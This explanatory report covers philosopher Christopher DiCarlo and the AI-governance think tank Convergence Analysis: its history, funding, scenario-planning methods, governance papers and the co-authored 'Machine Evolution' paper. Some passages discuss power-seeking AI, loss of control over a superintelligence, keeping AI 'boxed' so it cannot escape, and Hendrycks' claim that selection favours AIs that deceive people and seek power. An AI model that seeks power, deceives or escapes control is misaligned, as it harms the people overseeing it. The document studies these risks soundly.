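# Christopher DiCarlo's work with Convergence Analysis on AI scenarios and governance

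## Convergence Analysis and DiCarlo's role there

Christopher DiCarlo is a Canadian philosopher, a teacher of critical thinking, and the author of *Building a God* (2025), a book for general readers on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He has worked as senior researcher and ethicist at Convergence Analysis, a non-profit think tank that studies how advanced AI might develop and how laws, institutions and agreements could direct it (AI governance).

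DiCarlo usually appears in public under the Convergence name, but his colleagues produce most of the think tank's research. His own contribution is mainly public education, though he also co-wrote a paper.

### From collaboration to institute

Convergence began in 2017 as a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain. In *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024) describe steady foundational work up to 2021, when the two founders and various collaborators studied how to reduce existential risk. They posted some of the results on the EA Forum and LessWrong, discussion sites where many AI safety researchers publish, and advised individuals and groups such as Lionheart Ventures. Their subjects extended beyond AI. In its profile on the donation site Every.org, Convergence lists nuclear technology and bioengineering alongside AI as sources of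 both opportunity and danger, and calls its approach "strategy research".

Between 2021 and 2023 the group hired more people and prepared to become a proper institution. It relaunched on 7 March 2024 as an institute for AI scenario and governance research. Kristoffersson and Cheng counted ten academics and professionals on the team, with backgrounds ranging from hardware and mathematics to ethics. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, says the staff grew from eight to nine over the year. The small team has people in the UK, the US, Canada and Portugal.

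### Four terms

Convergence's stated mission is a safe and flourishing future "in a world with transformative AI". Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Capability alone doesn't qualify a system as TAI, but a collection of fairly narrow systems could qualify if together they upended the economy. Convergence's researchers chose TAI as the milestone for their scenarios partly because it focuses on social and technical impact, and partly because the existing literature defines it well.

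Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is defined by ability. It is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* sets a higher bar, defining AGI as AI that beats humans at all tasks, including all economically valuable work. DiCarlo sets the bar higher still in his lectures. Robert Bernstein heard him speak to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara and described the talk in *Building a God*, an article that shares the main title of DiCarlo's book. According to Bernstein, DiCarlo said that an AGI can do anything a human can do but much faster, acts as an autonomous agent, and can improve itself.

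DiCarlo's argument about superintelligence depends on the last item in that description. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. DiCarlo holds that AGI will inevitably produce it, because a system that can improve itself will not stop at the human level. If "AGI" includes self-improvement by definition, that conclusion seems almost automatic. Someone who uses the ordinary definition can agree that AGI is coming and still ask whether it will be able to redesign itself, how fast, and whether people will allow it.

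An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, though usage varies here too. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, applies the term to AI's potential to cause severe damage to human well-being on a global scale. That wording could include a terrible disaster from which humanity recovered. From here on, "existential risk" has the first, stricter meaning, which excludes such disasters.

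### Three programmes

Convergence's theory of change, its account of how its work is supposed to achieve its goals, has three steps: understanding the problem, describing concretely what people can do about it, and then informing the right people. Convergence set up one programme for each step.

Convergence's scenario research, now called AI Clarity, seeks understanding through scenario planning. Researchers describe several distinct futures and test strategies against each, instead of relying on one forecast. Kristoffersson and Cheng described the procedure at the launch. Researchers trace pathways to disaster and review scenarios that others have proposed. They identify the parameters on which those scenarios differ, and combine these parameters in new ways to generate new scenarios. Then they collect proposed strategies, check how each would do across the whole set, and recommend those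 that best reduce existential risk in all the plausible cases. The research initially focused on futures in which TAI arrives within fifteen years. Convergence intends the work for decision-makers and other people working on AI safety.

Convergence Analysis reports that in 2024 this programme produced ten articles and reports totalling over 170 pages, held a conference on the economic effects of AI, and built a network of more than 30 scenario researchers. There is some outside evidence that others used the work. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations drew on the programme while writing their own scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, and they met regularly with others in the network to criticise each other's drafts. Convergence calls the network the first cross-organisational coalition of AI scenario researchers. The Centre's researchers call it "an informal study group",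 which gives a better idea of what went on, though both descriptions could be accurate.

The governance programme starts from policy proposals. By early 2024 there were dozens of public calls for AI rules, and for many of them nobody had worked out in detail whether the rule was feasible, whether it would reduce risk, or what harmful side effects it might have. Kristoffersson and Cheng complained that a policymaker or chief executive had to spend many weeks going through dozens of scattered sources to reach an informed view. Convergence responded with a primer on existing regulation in the US, China and the EU, and with long reports on single proposals, such as a register of AI chips. The programme produced nine articles and reports in 2024, totalling over 300 pages.

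DiCarlo's role is in AI Awareness, the public education programme, which includes the book, the podcast, courses, lectures and media interviews. The programme is aimed at policymakers as well as the general public, on the reasoning that people had heard AI could be dangerous but knew little about how the danger might arise or what society could do about it. Convergence reported coverage in ten major outlets and 184,000 TikTok views for the year, as well as a little over 200 newsletter subscriptions, which are perhaps a better guide to how many people wanted to hear more.

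The boundaries between the programmes are loose. At the launch, Convergence listed *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, a large academic anthology, under AI Awareness. A year later it listed the book under governance, where it fits much better. The programmes are also less connected than the theory of change suggests. Convergence gives several examples of one project leading to another. For instance, the survey of regulation exposed a lack of research on registering AI models, which led to a report on the subject, and the scenario work led to the economics conference. But none of these examples connects one programme to another. The theory most needs a link from the research to the public, and this is harder to find in Convergence's account of its year.

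### Who wrote what

In its review of 2024, Convergence attached DiCarlo's name to exactly one item, *Building a God*. Other evidence adds three more.

One is the podcast *All Thinks Considered*, which Kristoffersson and Cheng say DiCarlo hosts. Convergence counted 23 episodes among its outputs for 2024. The Apple Podcasts listing shows 41 episodes between 2023 and 2025, with DiCarlo as creator and copyright holder (DiCarlo, 2023). So the series started before the institute's public launch, and it looks more like a personal project that Convergence adopted than a product of the research team.

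Convergence also ran two introductory courses on AI ethics with the Life Institute at Toronto Metropolitan University. It did not name the instructor, but it was very likely DiCarlo, who often teaches at the Life Institute, according to the speaker biography *Christopher DiCarlo*.

The remaining item is the only piece of research in the group. In *Machine Evolution*, Bullock, DiCarlo and McKernon compare how machines change over generations with biological evolution. They state in their authorship note that each of them contributed substantially to the argument and that Kristoffersson gave several rounds of feedback. Nobody outside the team can tell which ideas in the paper are DiCarlo's.

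Convergence lists most of its governance and scenario reports by title alone, so the absence of DiCarlo's name is weak evidence by itself that he did not work on them. But the people who are credited on specific projects are his colleagues or outside partners. Justin Bullock, then a senior researcher at Convergence, produced and edited the Oxford handbook. Elliot McKernon led the report on registers of AI models, written with Gillian Hadfield. Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures worked with the team on its comparison of global governance strategies. Cheng, formerly the AI governance lead, researched chip registries and hosted the conference on AI's economic impacts. DiCarlo is not named in any of these credits, and it would be wrong to cite the reports as his work or to treat their conclusions as his views.

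DiCarlo also publishes on AI outside Convergence. *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence* (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025) is a conversation in which he argues that private industry is speeding towards AGI without adequate oversight.

This division of labour fits DiCarlo's background, since he came to AI from philosophy and teaching, not from computer science or policy. His biography for *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2025), a June webinar from the Ontario online-learning organisation Contact North, lists teaching in the biology department at the University of Toronto Mississauga, a past visiting post in anthropology at Harvard, and the ethics chair of the Canadian Mental Health Association. He also founded a consulting business, Critical Thinking Solutions. An older biography, VoiceAmerica's *Christopher DiCarlo PhD*, adds that schools in Guatemala, Rwanda, Uganda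 and Ghana adopted a teaching programme that grew out of that business. His earlier books, including *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass*, are guides to arguing well.

DiCarlo's interest in AI predates his job at Convergence. He told the Santa Barbara audience that in the 1990s, while working on his doctorate, he tried to get support for a system that would help legislators by drawing inferences that humans miss. Everyone liked the idea, but nobody funded it. He also wrote an article for an engineering journal on the need to keep such a system "boxed" so it could not escape and do harm. He said that he and his colleagues thought at the time that the danger was a century away.

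Bernstein also reports that DiCarlo's job at Convergence "is the Alignment Problem", the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. None of the credited outputs is technical research on AI systems, so the phrase more likely refers to the ethical side of the problem, that is, which values a machine should have and why a superintelligence would care about ours.

### Money, and what has happened since

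Convergence's 2024 budget was $950,000, including $768,000 for salaries and associated costs and $77,000 for the economics conference. It also included $40,000 for publicity for *Building a God*, more than twice the $15,000 for offices.

Convergence Analysis raised about $800,000, less than it had budgeted. The largest named funder was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It gave $280,000 from a programme on concentration of power and $77,000 for the conference, together nearly 45 per cent of the year's fundraising. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $87,000. Earlier funders paid $300,000 they had already promised, and new individual donors gave $50,000.

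That left little in reserve, and in March 2025 Convergence warned that its funding would run out in June. It had raised $200,000 in January and February towards a projected budget of $875,000. It asked for $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve. It also said that $4.15 million would let it add eleven people.

Convergence stayed open past June. Early in 2026 it was seeking $250,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund for a new project, a guide for governments on preparing for AGI (*AI Readiness Objectives for AGI Preparedness*). Researcher Gwyn Glasser leads the project, with support from McKernon and Kristoffersson. Donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already paid for roughly one researcher for a year, and that money was due to last until May 2026. Without more, the team expected to pause the project indefinitely. It is unclear whether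 the appeal succeeded. The figures cover only this project, but they fall well short of the expansion Convergence had hoped for a year earlier.

Some senior people have also moved on. The appeal lists Bullock as an outside adviser from ARI, an advocacy group. Future of Life Institute's *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)* confirmed in January 2026 that Cheng is now director of research at the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that wants everyone to share in the economic gains from AI. Cheng also leads the AGI Social Contract, a group of experts working on economic policy for a world with AGI. In March 2025, Convergence called the group its largest current initiative. The scenario network, however, has grown to roughly 60 researchers, according to Manifund's page for the appeal.

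DiCarlo's post at Convergence is well documented up to 2025. Kristoffersson and Cheng called him a senior researcher in March 2024, and Contact North gave his full title as senior researcher and ethicist in June 2025. The latest evidence that can be even roughly dated is the Santa Barbara talk, where he mentioned his job at Convergence and closed with a link to its website. Bernstein's article is undated, but it mentions a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that had "just" come out, which puts the talk around autumn 2025. Undated biographies such as Big Think's *Christopher DiCarlo* still give the title but don't show when he last held it.

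There is less evidence of his role after that. The 2026 appeal does not list DiCarlo, but it covers only one project's team and advisers. When Probus Oshawa, a local social club, announced his June 2026 talk on AI, it introduced him as a former associate professor at UOIT, the university in Oshawa, and did not mention Convergence. The club may have chosen that post because its members would recognise it. DiCarlo may well still work at Convergence, but no dated source from 2026 confirms it.

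## How Convergence studies AI scenarios and governance

DiCarlo's colleagues and their outside partners wrote Convergence's main studies of AI scenarios and governance, and DiCarlo gave feedback on at least one of them.

### Scenarios alongside forecasts

Convergence turned to scenarios because forecasting has a poor record on AI. Katzke (2024) reviewed that record in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (short for existential risk). AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Skilled forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, but nothing in the past is similar enough to the arrival of transformative AI. On one set of yes-or-no questions about AI, users of the forecasting site Metaculus earned a Brier score of 0.207. A perfect score is 0, and always answering "50 per cent" earns 0.25, so they did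 only slightly better than guessing. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, top forecasters and specialists debated for months and still disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI.

Scenario planning starts with choosing what Katzke calls strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which policies make sense. Common ones are the time left until TAI, how suddenly it arrives, and how hard the alignment problem is. The researcher gives each parameter a few possible values and combines them into scenarios. Katzke's example has nine scenarios, which combine three timelines for AGI (about five years, about twenty, or not in any foreseeable period) with three levels of alignment difficulty (easy, moderately hard or very hard).

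Next, the researcher collects previously proposed strategies and assesses how well each would work in each of the nine scenarios. In *AI Clarity*, Bullock, Katzke and colleagues (2024) planned to look especially for moments when an intervention could turn a disastrous path into a safe one.

The combinations matter because the effect of one parameter, such as timelines, can depend on others, such as how hard alignment is. Most people worried about AI would prefer to have twenty years to prepare rather than five. But if alignment turned out to be easy, an earlier arrival might be better, since the benefits would come sooner.

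The number of combinations grows very fast as parameters are added. Katzke describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield with four parameters of three values each and one of six, which gives 486 scenarios. Hua and Belfield examined the parameters mostly one at a time. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which produced more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce these to four representative scenarios. That makes the problem manageable, but the four scenarios are only as good as the expert forecasts behind them, and the weakness of expert forecasts was the reason for trying scenarios.

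Scenario planning cannot assign probabilities to scenarios. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but Katzke expects most to work in some and fail in others, so someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely. Convergence therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. It can show which forecasts are worth making. The results also depend on the parameters chosen, and Katzke says no single set is correct. If the researchers leave out something important, they never test any strategy against it.

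### An example: agency and power-seeking

Katzke applied the method in *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-risk* (2024), a study for Convergence Analysis. The study uses two parameters with two values each. The first is whether TAI will be agentic by default, meaning that it will have something like beliefs, goals and intentions and act on them. The second is whether such agents will seek power by default.

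The usual reason to expect power-seeking is instrumental convergence, the idea that things such as money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Katzke accepts the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that this can't be true of every goal. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen goals would tend to pick options that keep more choices open later, but this tendency could be slight. Katzke replies that an AI's goals wouldn't be random, because people would train it on human data and build it to pursue the kinds of goals people have, and power helps with many of those goals.

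Even so, a very capable system might not act on this. Its behaviour could come from a collection of learned habits that work very well on familiar tasks but never lead it to plan to take control. Or TAI might not be a single agent. Eric Drexler, whose work Katzke discusses, proposed that superintelligence could consist of many narrow services, such as translation, none of which needs long-term goals.

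Katzke ends with four scenarios:

| | Agents seek power by default | Agents do not seek power by default |
|---|---|---|
| **TAI is agentic by default** | Catastrophe is the default outcome, so don't build TAI. | Put other dangers first, and consider whether AIs deserve moral standing as collaborators. |
| **TAI is not agentic by default** | Don't build agents, and quickly develop defences in case someone does. | Treat AI as a tool and concentrate on dangers such as misuse. |

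The bottom-left case is less safe than it looks because a single developer who built an agent could endanger everyone else. Katzke calls this part of the study speculative and admits that agency and power-seeking are matters of degree. The grid is still useful because the responses to its cases conflict. A ban on TAI is essential in one case but could prevent large benefits in another, so the next step would be to find out which case applies.

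There is now more evidence on the first parameter. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper co-written by the philosopher Peter Railton, observes in its abstract that AI development increasingly relies on systems' capacity to act on the world and on other agents. AI companies already sell agents widely, which makes the bottom row look less likely than it did in 2024. The second parameter is still open.

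### Threshold 2030

Convergence and Metaculus tried out scenarios with outside experts at the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. Convergence's annual review reports 25 experts, while *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters. The participants came from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UN, the OECD and MIT.

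The organisers gave them three versions of AI in 2030. In the mildest, language models have improved but still act only on human instructions. In the middle one, AI beats people at 95 per cent of well-defined tasks but is worse at combining tasks and dealing with people. In the most extreme, AI outperforms people at all cognitive work and could replace them in nearly every job.

The participants first wrote about what life and the economy would be like in each scenario. On the second day they split into five groups and drew causal diagrams of how AI might affect productivity, the spread of AI itself, inequality, incomes in developing countries and quality of life. They also made forecasts, which the organisers told them to base on their own expectations rather than on the scenarios.

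Many of them expected AI to concentrate wealth among the owners of capital and to affect sectors and countries very unevenly. Some of the writing on the extreme scenario described unemployment of 40 per cent. Yet the forecasts for 2030 were modest, with 9 per cent fewer programmers, 6 per cent more physicians, and little change in labour's share of world income. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to an expectation that AI will spread slowly. That is probably part of the reason, but we can't tell from the forecasts whether someone thinks the AI in the extreme scenario won't exist by 2030 or thinks it will exist but businesses will be slow to use it.

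Participants disagreed most sharply about labour's share of income. One side argued that adoption would be slow and that AI would make workers more productive. The other said AI was already moving from helping workers to replacing them, for example in call centres. Most participants eventually settled on a roughly stable share by 2030, partly because earlier technologies such as the internet hadn't changed it much.

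The forecast of a stable share looks less likely now, at least for the US, where the share fell to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But the conference forecast was for the whole world, and the US share was already shrinking, so the US figure alone doesn't refute it.

A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives some support to the conference's design. It covers 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. As InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* explains, the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from a given level of AI, and less because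 they expected AI to improve at different speeds. If so, it makes sense to fix the level of AI in advance and have economists argue about its effects.

### Seven routes to transformative AI by 2035

The premise of Threshold 2030 was that advanced AI would arrive. In Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (2025), Zershaaneh Qureshi examined how it might do so within ten years, concentrating on two mechanisms. Compute scaling means training AI with ever more computing power. Recursive improvement means that AI progress leads to more AI progress, either directly, when AI systems do AI research, or indirectly, for example when AI earns money that companies spend on more chips.

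Qureshi built five scenarios from these mechanisms:

| Route | Compute scaling | What produces TAI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Continues | Scaling is enough |
| Rising Tide | Hits a serious bottleneck | Indirect feedback gets progress moving again |
| New Spark | Hits a serious bottleneck | AI doing AI research keeps progress at its current pace |
| New Engine | Hits a serious bottleneck | AI doing AI research speeds progress up |
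| Dual Engine | Continues | Scaling and AI research by AI speed progress up together |

The other two routes involve a new approach to building AI that depends on neither mechanism. Qureshi finds all seven plausible and argues that having so many routes should make people more confident that TAI could come by 2035.

One reader fairly objected that seven "plausibles" might not make a "likely". The five routes in the table are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added, but the total could still be small if each route is very unlikely. Anyone can also make the list longer by splitting one route into two. Qureshi agreed that numbers would help and had tried a simple model, but its results changed greatly with small changes in the inputs. Qureshi thinks the study is most useful as a guide to the debate.

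In late 2026, Dual Engine seems to fit events best, because developers are still adding computing power and AI does a growing share of the research at leading labs. If that growing share counts as the start of direct recursive improvement, it rules out Straight Path, in which AI never automates AI research to that degree. It would still not show how much faster progress will get.

### Theories of victory

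Scenarios can't provide a goal for AI governance. In *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* (2024), written for Convergence Analysis, Katzke and Bullock argue that the goal should be existential security, a state in which existential risk from AI stays negligible indefinitely, or at least long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. A theory of victory describes such a state and a plausible way to reach it.

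This is a demanding standard. A low but constant risk doesn't meet it, because the risk accumulates. Katzke's article on scenario planning gives the example of a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, which amounts to about a 63 per cent chance over a century (1 − 0.99^100). Katzke and Bullock also want humanity to keep its options open, which rules out a safe but permanent tyranny.

They discuss three candidates. The first is a moratorium, an international agreement to stop AI development beyond a certain point, with tight control of computing power. But countries have strong reasons to cheat and have rarely cooperated on anything like this scale.

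An "AI Leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that has the power to enforce security. One country might create it before any other does, or several might agree to set it up. A mistake in its design could be permanent. Katzke and Bullock compare the idea with Bertrand Russell's suggestion in 1945 that the US use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to impose disarmament on other countries.

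Defensive acceleration means developing protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones. But companies may have little reason to put defence first, and it is hard to predict how a technology will be used.

Katzke and Bullock don't choose between the three. They say that a theory of victory should hold up across all plausible scenarios, and that a robust one would probably be a set of conditional plans, with one strategy if a certain scenario occurs and another if it doesn't. This approach is sensible, but governments would have to know which scenario they were in, perhaps before the evidence was clear.

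Sammy Martin, Bullock and Katzke took this further in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), which compares three strategies under different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty: cooperative development; "strategic advantage", in which the US or an alliance takes control of AI labs and builds aligned transformative AI first; and a global moratorium to buy time for safety work. Cooperative development does best when alignment is easy and there is plenty of time. The lack of probabilities matters here too, because anyone who thinks short timelines or hard alignment are likely has more reason to favour a moratorium.

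### Registries, the race and a global agency

Convergence has also worked on more modest policies. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Hadfield and colleagues proposed that countries keep official registers of AI models, and recommended how to design and enforce them. They argued that governments should be able to see as much of the AI industry as they do of other industries with similar risks. Governments can hardly inspect or restrict models they don't know about, though a register wouldn't make any model safe by itself.

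In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to people who want the US to build superintelligence before China does, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind that proposal: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

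The first danger is war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Either might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The US could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. The project would probably be too big to keep secret. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the US might lose.

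A country that avoided war could still lose control of its superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the country that built it, and that a race leaves less time for safety work. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power at home, and American democracy might not survive.

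Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that nobody raced and races only if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The solution is then to let each side check that the other isn't racing. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the wider economy.

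This last step is the least convincing. The companies with the strongest AI in 2026 develop it alongside their commercial products, with the same kinds of chips and data centres, and it isn't obvious how an inspector would tell the two apart. The rest of the argument is strong against its intended target, but it doesn't apply to someone who expects AI to bring gradual military gains that rivals can match.

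Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite *The Manhattan Trap* and use game theory to study when self-interest would lead countries to accept a moratorium. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of that work, they answer the objection that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They find that racing is the best choice under some conditions but not others. This finding supports the general idea of a trust dilemma but does not show that the US and China are in one.

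Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, considers what countries might do if they built AGI together. Bullock imagines a world with a single AGI, controlled mainly by a Global AGI Agency. The proposal has four elements:

- **Institutional backing:** the UN and the engineering association IEEE would support the agency, together with a coalition of governments and companies.
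- **Global collaboration:** the leading AI countries and companies would take part.
- **An "Open Agency" AGI:** the system would follow principles of structured transparency. Bullock contrasts this design with an AGI that acts as one unified agent.
- **Democratic accountability:** the public would have ways to hold the agency to account and to get access to the AGI.

Bullock lists ten difficulties, including international cooperation, resistance from companies, fair representation, security and the technical problem of building such an AGI. The most serious may be the centralisation of power. An agency strong enough to control the only AGI would need strong checks, and Bullock also lists the limits of democratic accountability as a difficulty. DiCarlo also calls for an international body, in a separate proposal.

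### Evidence of influence

In its review of 2024, Convergence Analysis claimed that its research had affected regulation in the EU and the US. It said the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included specific language from Convergence's recommendations on model registries. The code was still a draft at the time, and Convergence didn't identify the passages, so the claim is difficult to check.

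The American claim is less clear. Convergence said in one place that it had "consulted on" a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have made AI developers report on certain powerful models. Elsewhere it said its advice had "directly informed" the proposal. Consulting could mean commenting on the rule after the agency proposed it, which anyone can do, and a comment at that stage can't have shaped the proposal. Convergence was more candid about its work on chip registration, which led to a joint proposal with researchers from RAND and two other think tanks. That proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 and went no further.

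Evidence from outside Convergence is firmer but supports a more modest claim. The Centre for Future Generations, a member of Convergence's scenario network, confirms that it sought informal feedback from the programme, and the Centre's method is similar to the one Katzke describes. Its researchers reduced 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, then discarded the implausible ones and grouped the rest. But they name RAND, Shell, the UN's climate panel and a 2021 story by Daniel Kokotajlo as inspirations for building scenarios, and don't say they adopted any of Convergence's scenarios. As far as one can tell, Convergence helped improve the work but didn't determine its content.

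People in AI safety also appear to read the research. Notes hosted by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, summarise Katzke's article on scenario planning and the one on theories of victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites *The Manhattan Trap* in its discussion of the dangers of a race.

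## DiCarlo's paper on the evolution of machines

*Machine Evolution* is the only research paper that DiCarlo is known to have co-written at Convergence, and it has little in common with the think tank's scenario studies. In it, Bullock and colleagues ask how far biological evolution can explain the way machines change, and whether people will keep directing that change. They posted the paper on LessWrong with a warning that their findings were tentative. The magazine *Humanist Perspectives* later published a version with most of the text unchanged.

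### The comparison with biology

Bullock and colleagues define machine evolution as "the process by which machines change over successive generations". They define a tool as anything that extends human ability, a machine as a tool with its own power, and AI as a machine that directs itself to some extent. They chose to study machines because these come between simple tools and fully autonomous systems, and they think this is the stage at which people can most easily influence what happens next.

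They start from three trends that they call self-evident. Machines are becoming more capable, there are more and more computing machines, and machines play a growing part in designing and making other machines. To explain these trends they borrow five mechanisms from biology, which smartphones can illustrate:

| Mechanism | In organisms | In smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Offspring receive traits from their parents. | New models keep the screen, speaker and microchips of earlier ones. |
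| Reproduction | Parents produce new organisms. | Factories around the world build the latest model from one template. |
| Mutation | A genetic sequence changes. | Designers add extra camera lenses. |
| Recombination | Genetic material from different organisms mixes. | One device combines a phone, a camera and a computer. |
| Selection | Organisms with better-suited traits leave more offspring. | Buyers prefer touchscreens, and keypads disappear. |

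The recombination entry extends the examples Bullock and colleagues give, which are smart TVs, drones and the keytar. They call the last mechanism artificial selection, Darwin's term for selective breeding, because people choose which machine designs persist.

Bullock and colleagues then apply the mechanisms to the trends. They say that computing spread because it combined very successfully with other devices, and that the use of machines to make machines began as a mutation and caught on because it worked. This describes the trends in biological language more than it explains them, and it wouldn't help anyone predict which design will spread next. They also suspect that AI evolves mainly through software, but they leave that for later work. This omission is awkward because their conclusion is mostly about AI.

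### Where the comparison breaks down

Bullock and colleagues concede three differences between machines and organisms. The most important is that people direct technological change. Genetic mutations are accidental and usually harmful. Engineers make changes on purpose and remove the ones that fail. They also have reasons to make progress as fast as possible, while most species keep a moderate mutation rate because a higher one would bring more harmful mutations.

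Unlike blueprints, genes help build the organism as well as record its design. They are the only record of that design, so a gene that disappears from the population is lost unless the same mutation happens again. Engineers can store designs outside the machines, compare many before building any, and revive forgotten ideas. This makes machine evolution much faster and less wasteful.

The remaining difference is that machines don't reproduce sexually. Mass production is more like cloning, and Bullock and colleagues see no exact counterpart to sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates, even if it is otherwise a burden. For example, the Irish elk's antlers weighed 40 kg and may have contributed to its extinction. Marketing arguably comes close, since a showy feature can sell a phone without making it work better.

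Bullock and colleagues call machine change Lamarckian because people build on earlier improvements. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who wrote before Darwin, believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Giraffes don't evolve this way, but manufacturers do start from the improved version of the last model. Bullock and colleagues compare Lamarck's theory to Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly puts the Earth at the centre but still works for navigation at sea.

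The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar claim about AI in an April 2026 paper, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They expect that evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without relying on useful random mutations, and they find the potential speed alarming.

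### From natural selection to technoselection

Bullock and colleagues describe three kinds of selection, each adding to the earlier ones without replacing them. Natural selection is blind and slow. When the environment changes, a species survives only if some of its members happen to have suitable traits.

Artificial selection became possible once humans had the consciousness and language to think through their options. Breeders turned the grey wolf into the dachshund for hunting and the husky for transport, and farmers turned a wild grass called teosinte into maize. People have improved machines such as televisions in a similar way. The magazine version cites two 2010 papers for the claim about consciousness, in a footnote that doesn't name their author. The papers appear to be DiCarlo's, which is slight evidence that this part of the argument is his.

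Technoselection is the stage at which machines increasingly shape the design of later machines. Bullock and colleagues argue that human intelligence has proved a stronger selective force than nature, and they extrapolate that AI far surpassing human intelligence would be stronger still. Technoselection overlaps with recursive improvement, one of the mechanisms in Qureshi's routes to TAI, but it is broader because machines could shape their successors without making them better at AI research.

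Technoselection might arise in two ways as AI approaches AGI. Machines could become better at creating useful technology on their own, or they could develop some form of sentience, consciousness or self-awareness. Either would be enough, though both could happen. Bullock and colleagues therefore say that technoselection doesn't require consciousness, and that "blind technoselection" could be as productive or destructive as the reflective kind. This is reasonable, since a program can generate designs, test them and keep the best without being aware of anything, and natural selection has no awareness either.

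The paper leaves open whether machines will become conscious, but suggests that a machine's consciousness need not resemble ours, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. DiCarlo returns to the subject in *Building a God*.

The concept is weak because it has no clear threshold. Bullock and colleagues also describe technoselection as the point at which machines direct their own evolution "at least in part", which could already include the software that engineers have used for decades to help design computer chips. A stricter definition would require machines to decide which designs survive.

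### The objection from deliberate design

One commenter on LessWrong did not find the analogy very convincing. The commenter argued that evolution produces many things that no sensible designer would try, some of which happen to work, whereas machine learning advances because many people work deliberately towards their goals. A better algorithm also spreads between people much faster than a gene does through a population. The commenter thought organisations were a slightly better fit, since unsuccessful companies die out and new ones tend to copy the survivors.

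In a reply written on their behalf, the authors agreed that the comparison was "pretty inexact". They said they had introduced artificial selection for this reason and were looking for parallels, not an exact match. This answers the charge that they had confused design with blind evolution, but it also weakens their argument considerably. If the selection process is so different, knowing how natural selection works tells us little about where machines are heading.

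The commenter probably overstated how much of AI development is planned, though. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, says that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. They also don't fully understand the systems they produce. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich compare this to breeding before anyone knew about DNA, when a new variety of potato could turn out to be poisonous. If they are right, dogs and maize are better comparisons for AI than smartphones, whose designers know what each part does.

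### Does directed evolution make machines selfish?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich were responding to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that AI systems already meet three standard conditions for natural selection: they vary, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so he expects competition between companies and countries to favour AIs that deceive people and seek power.

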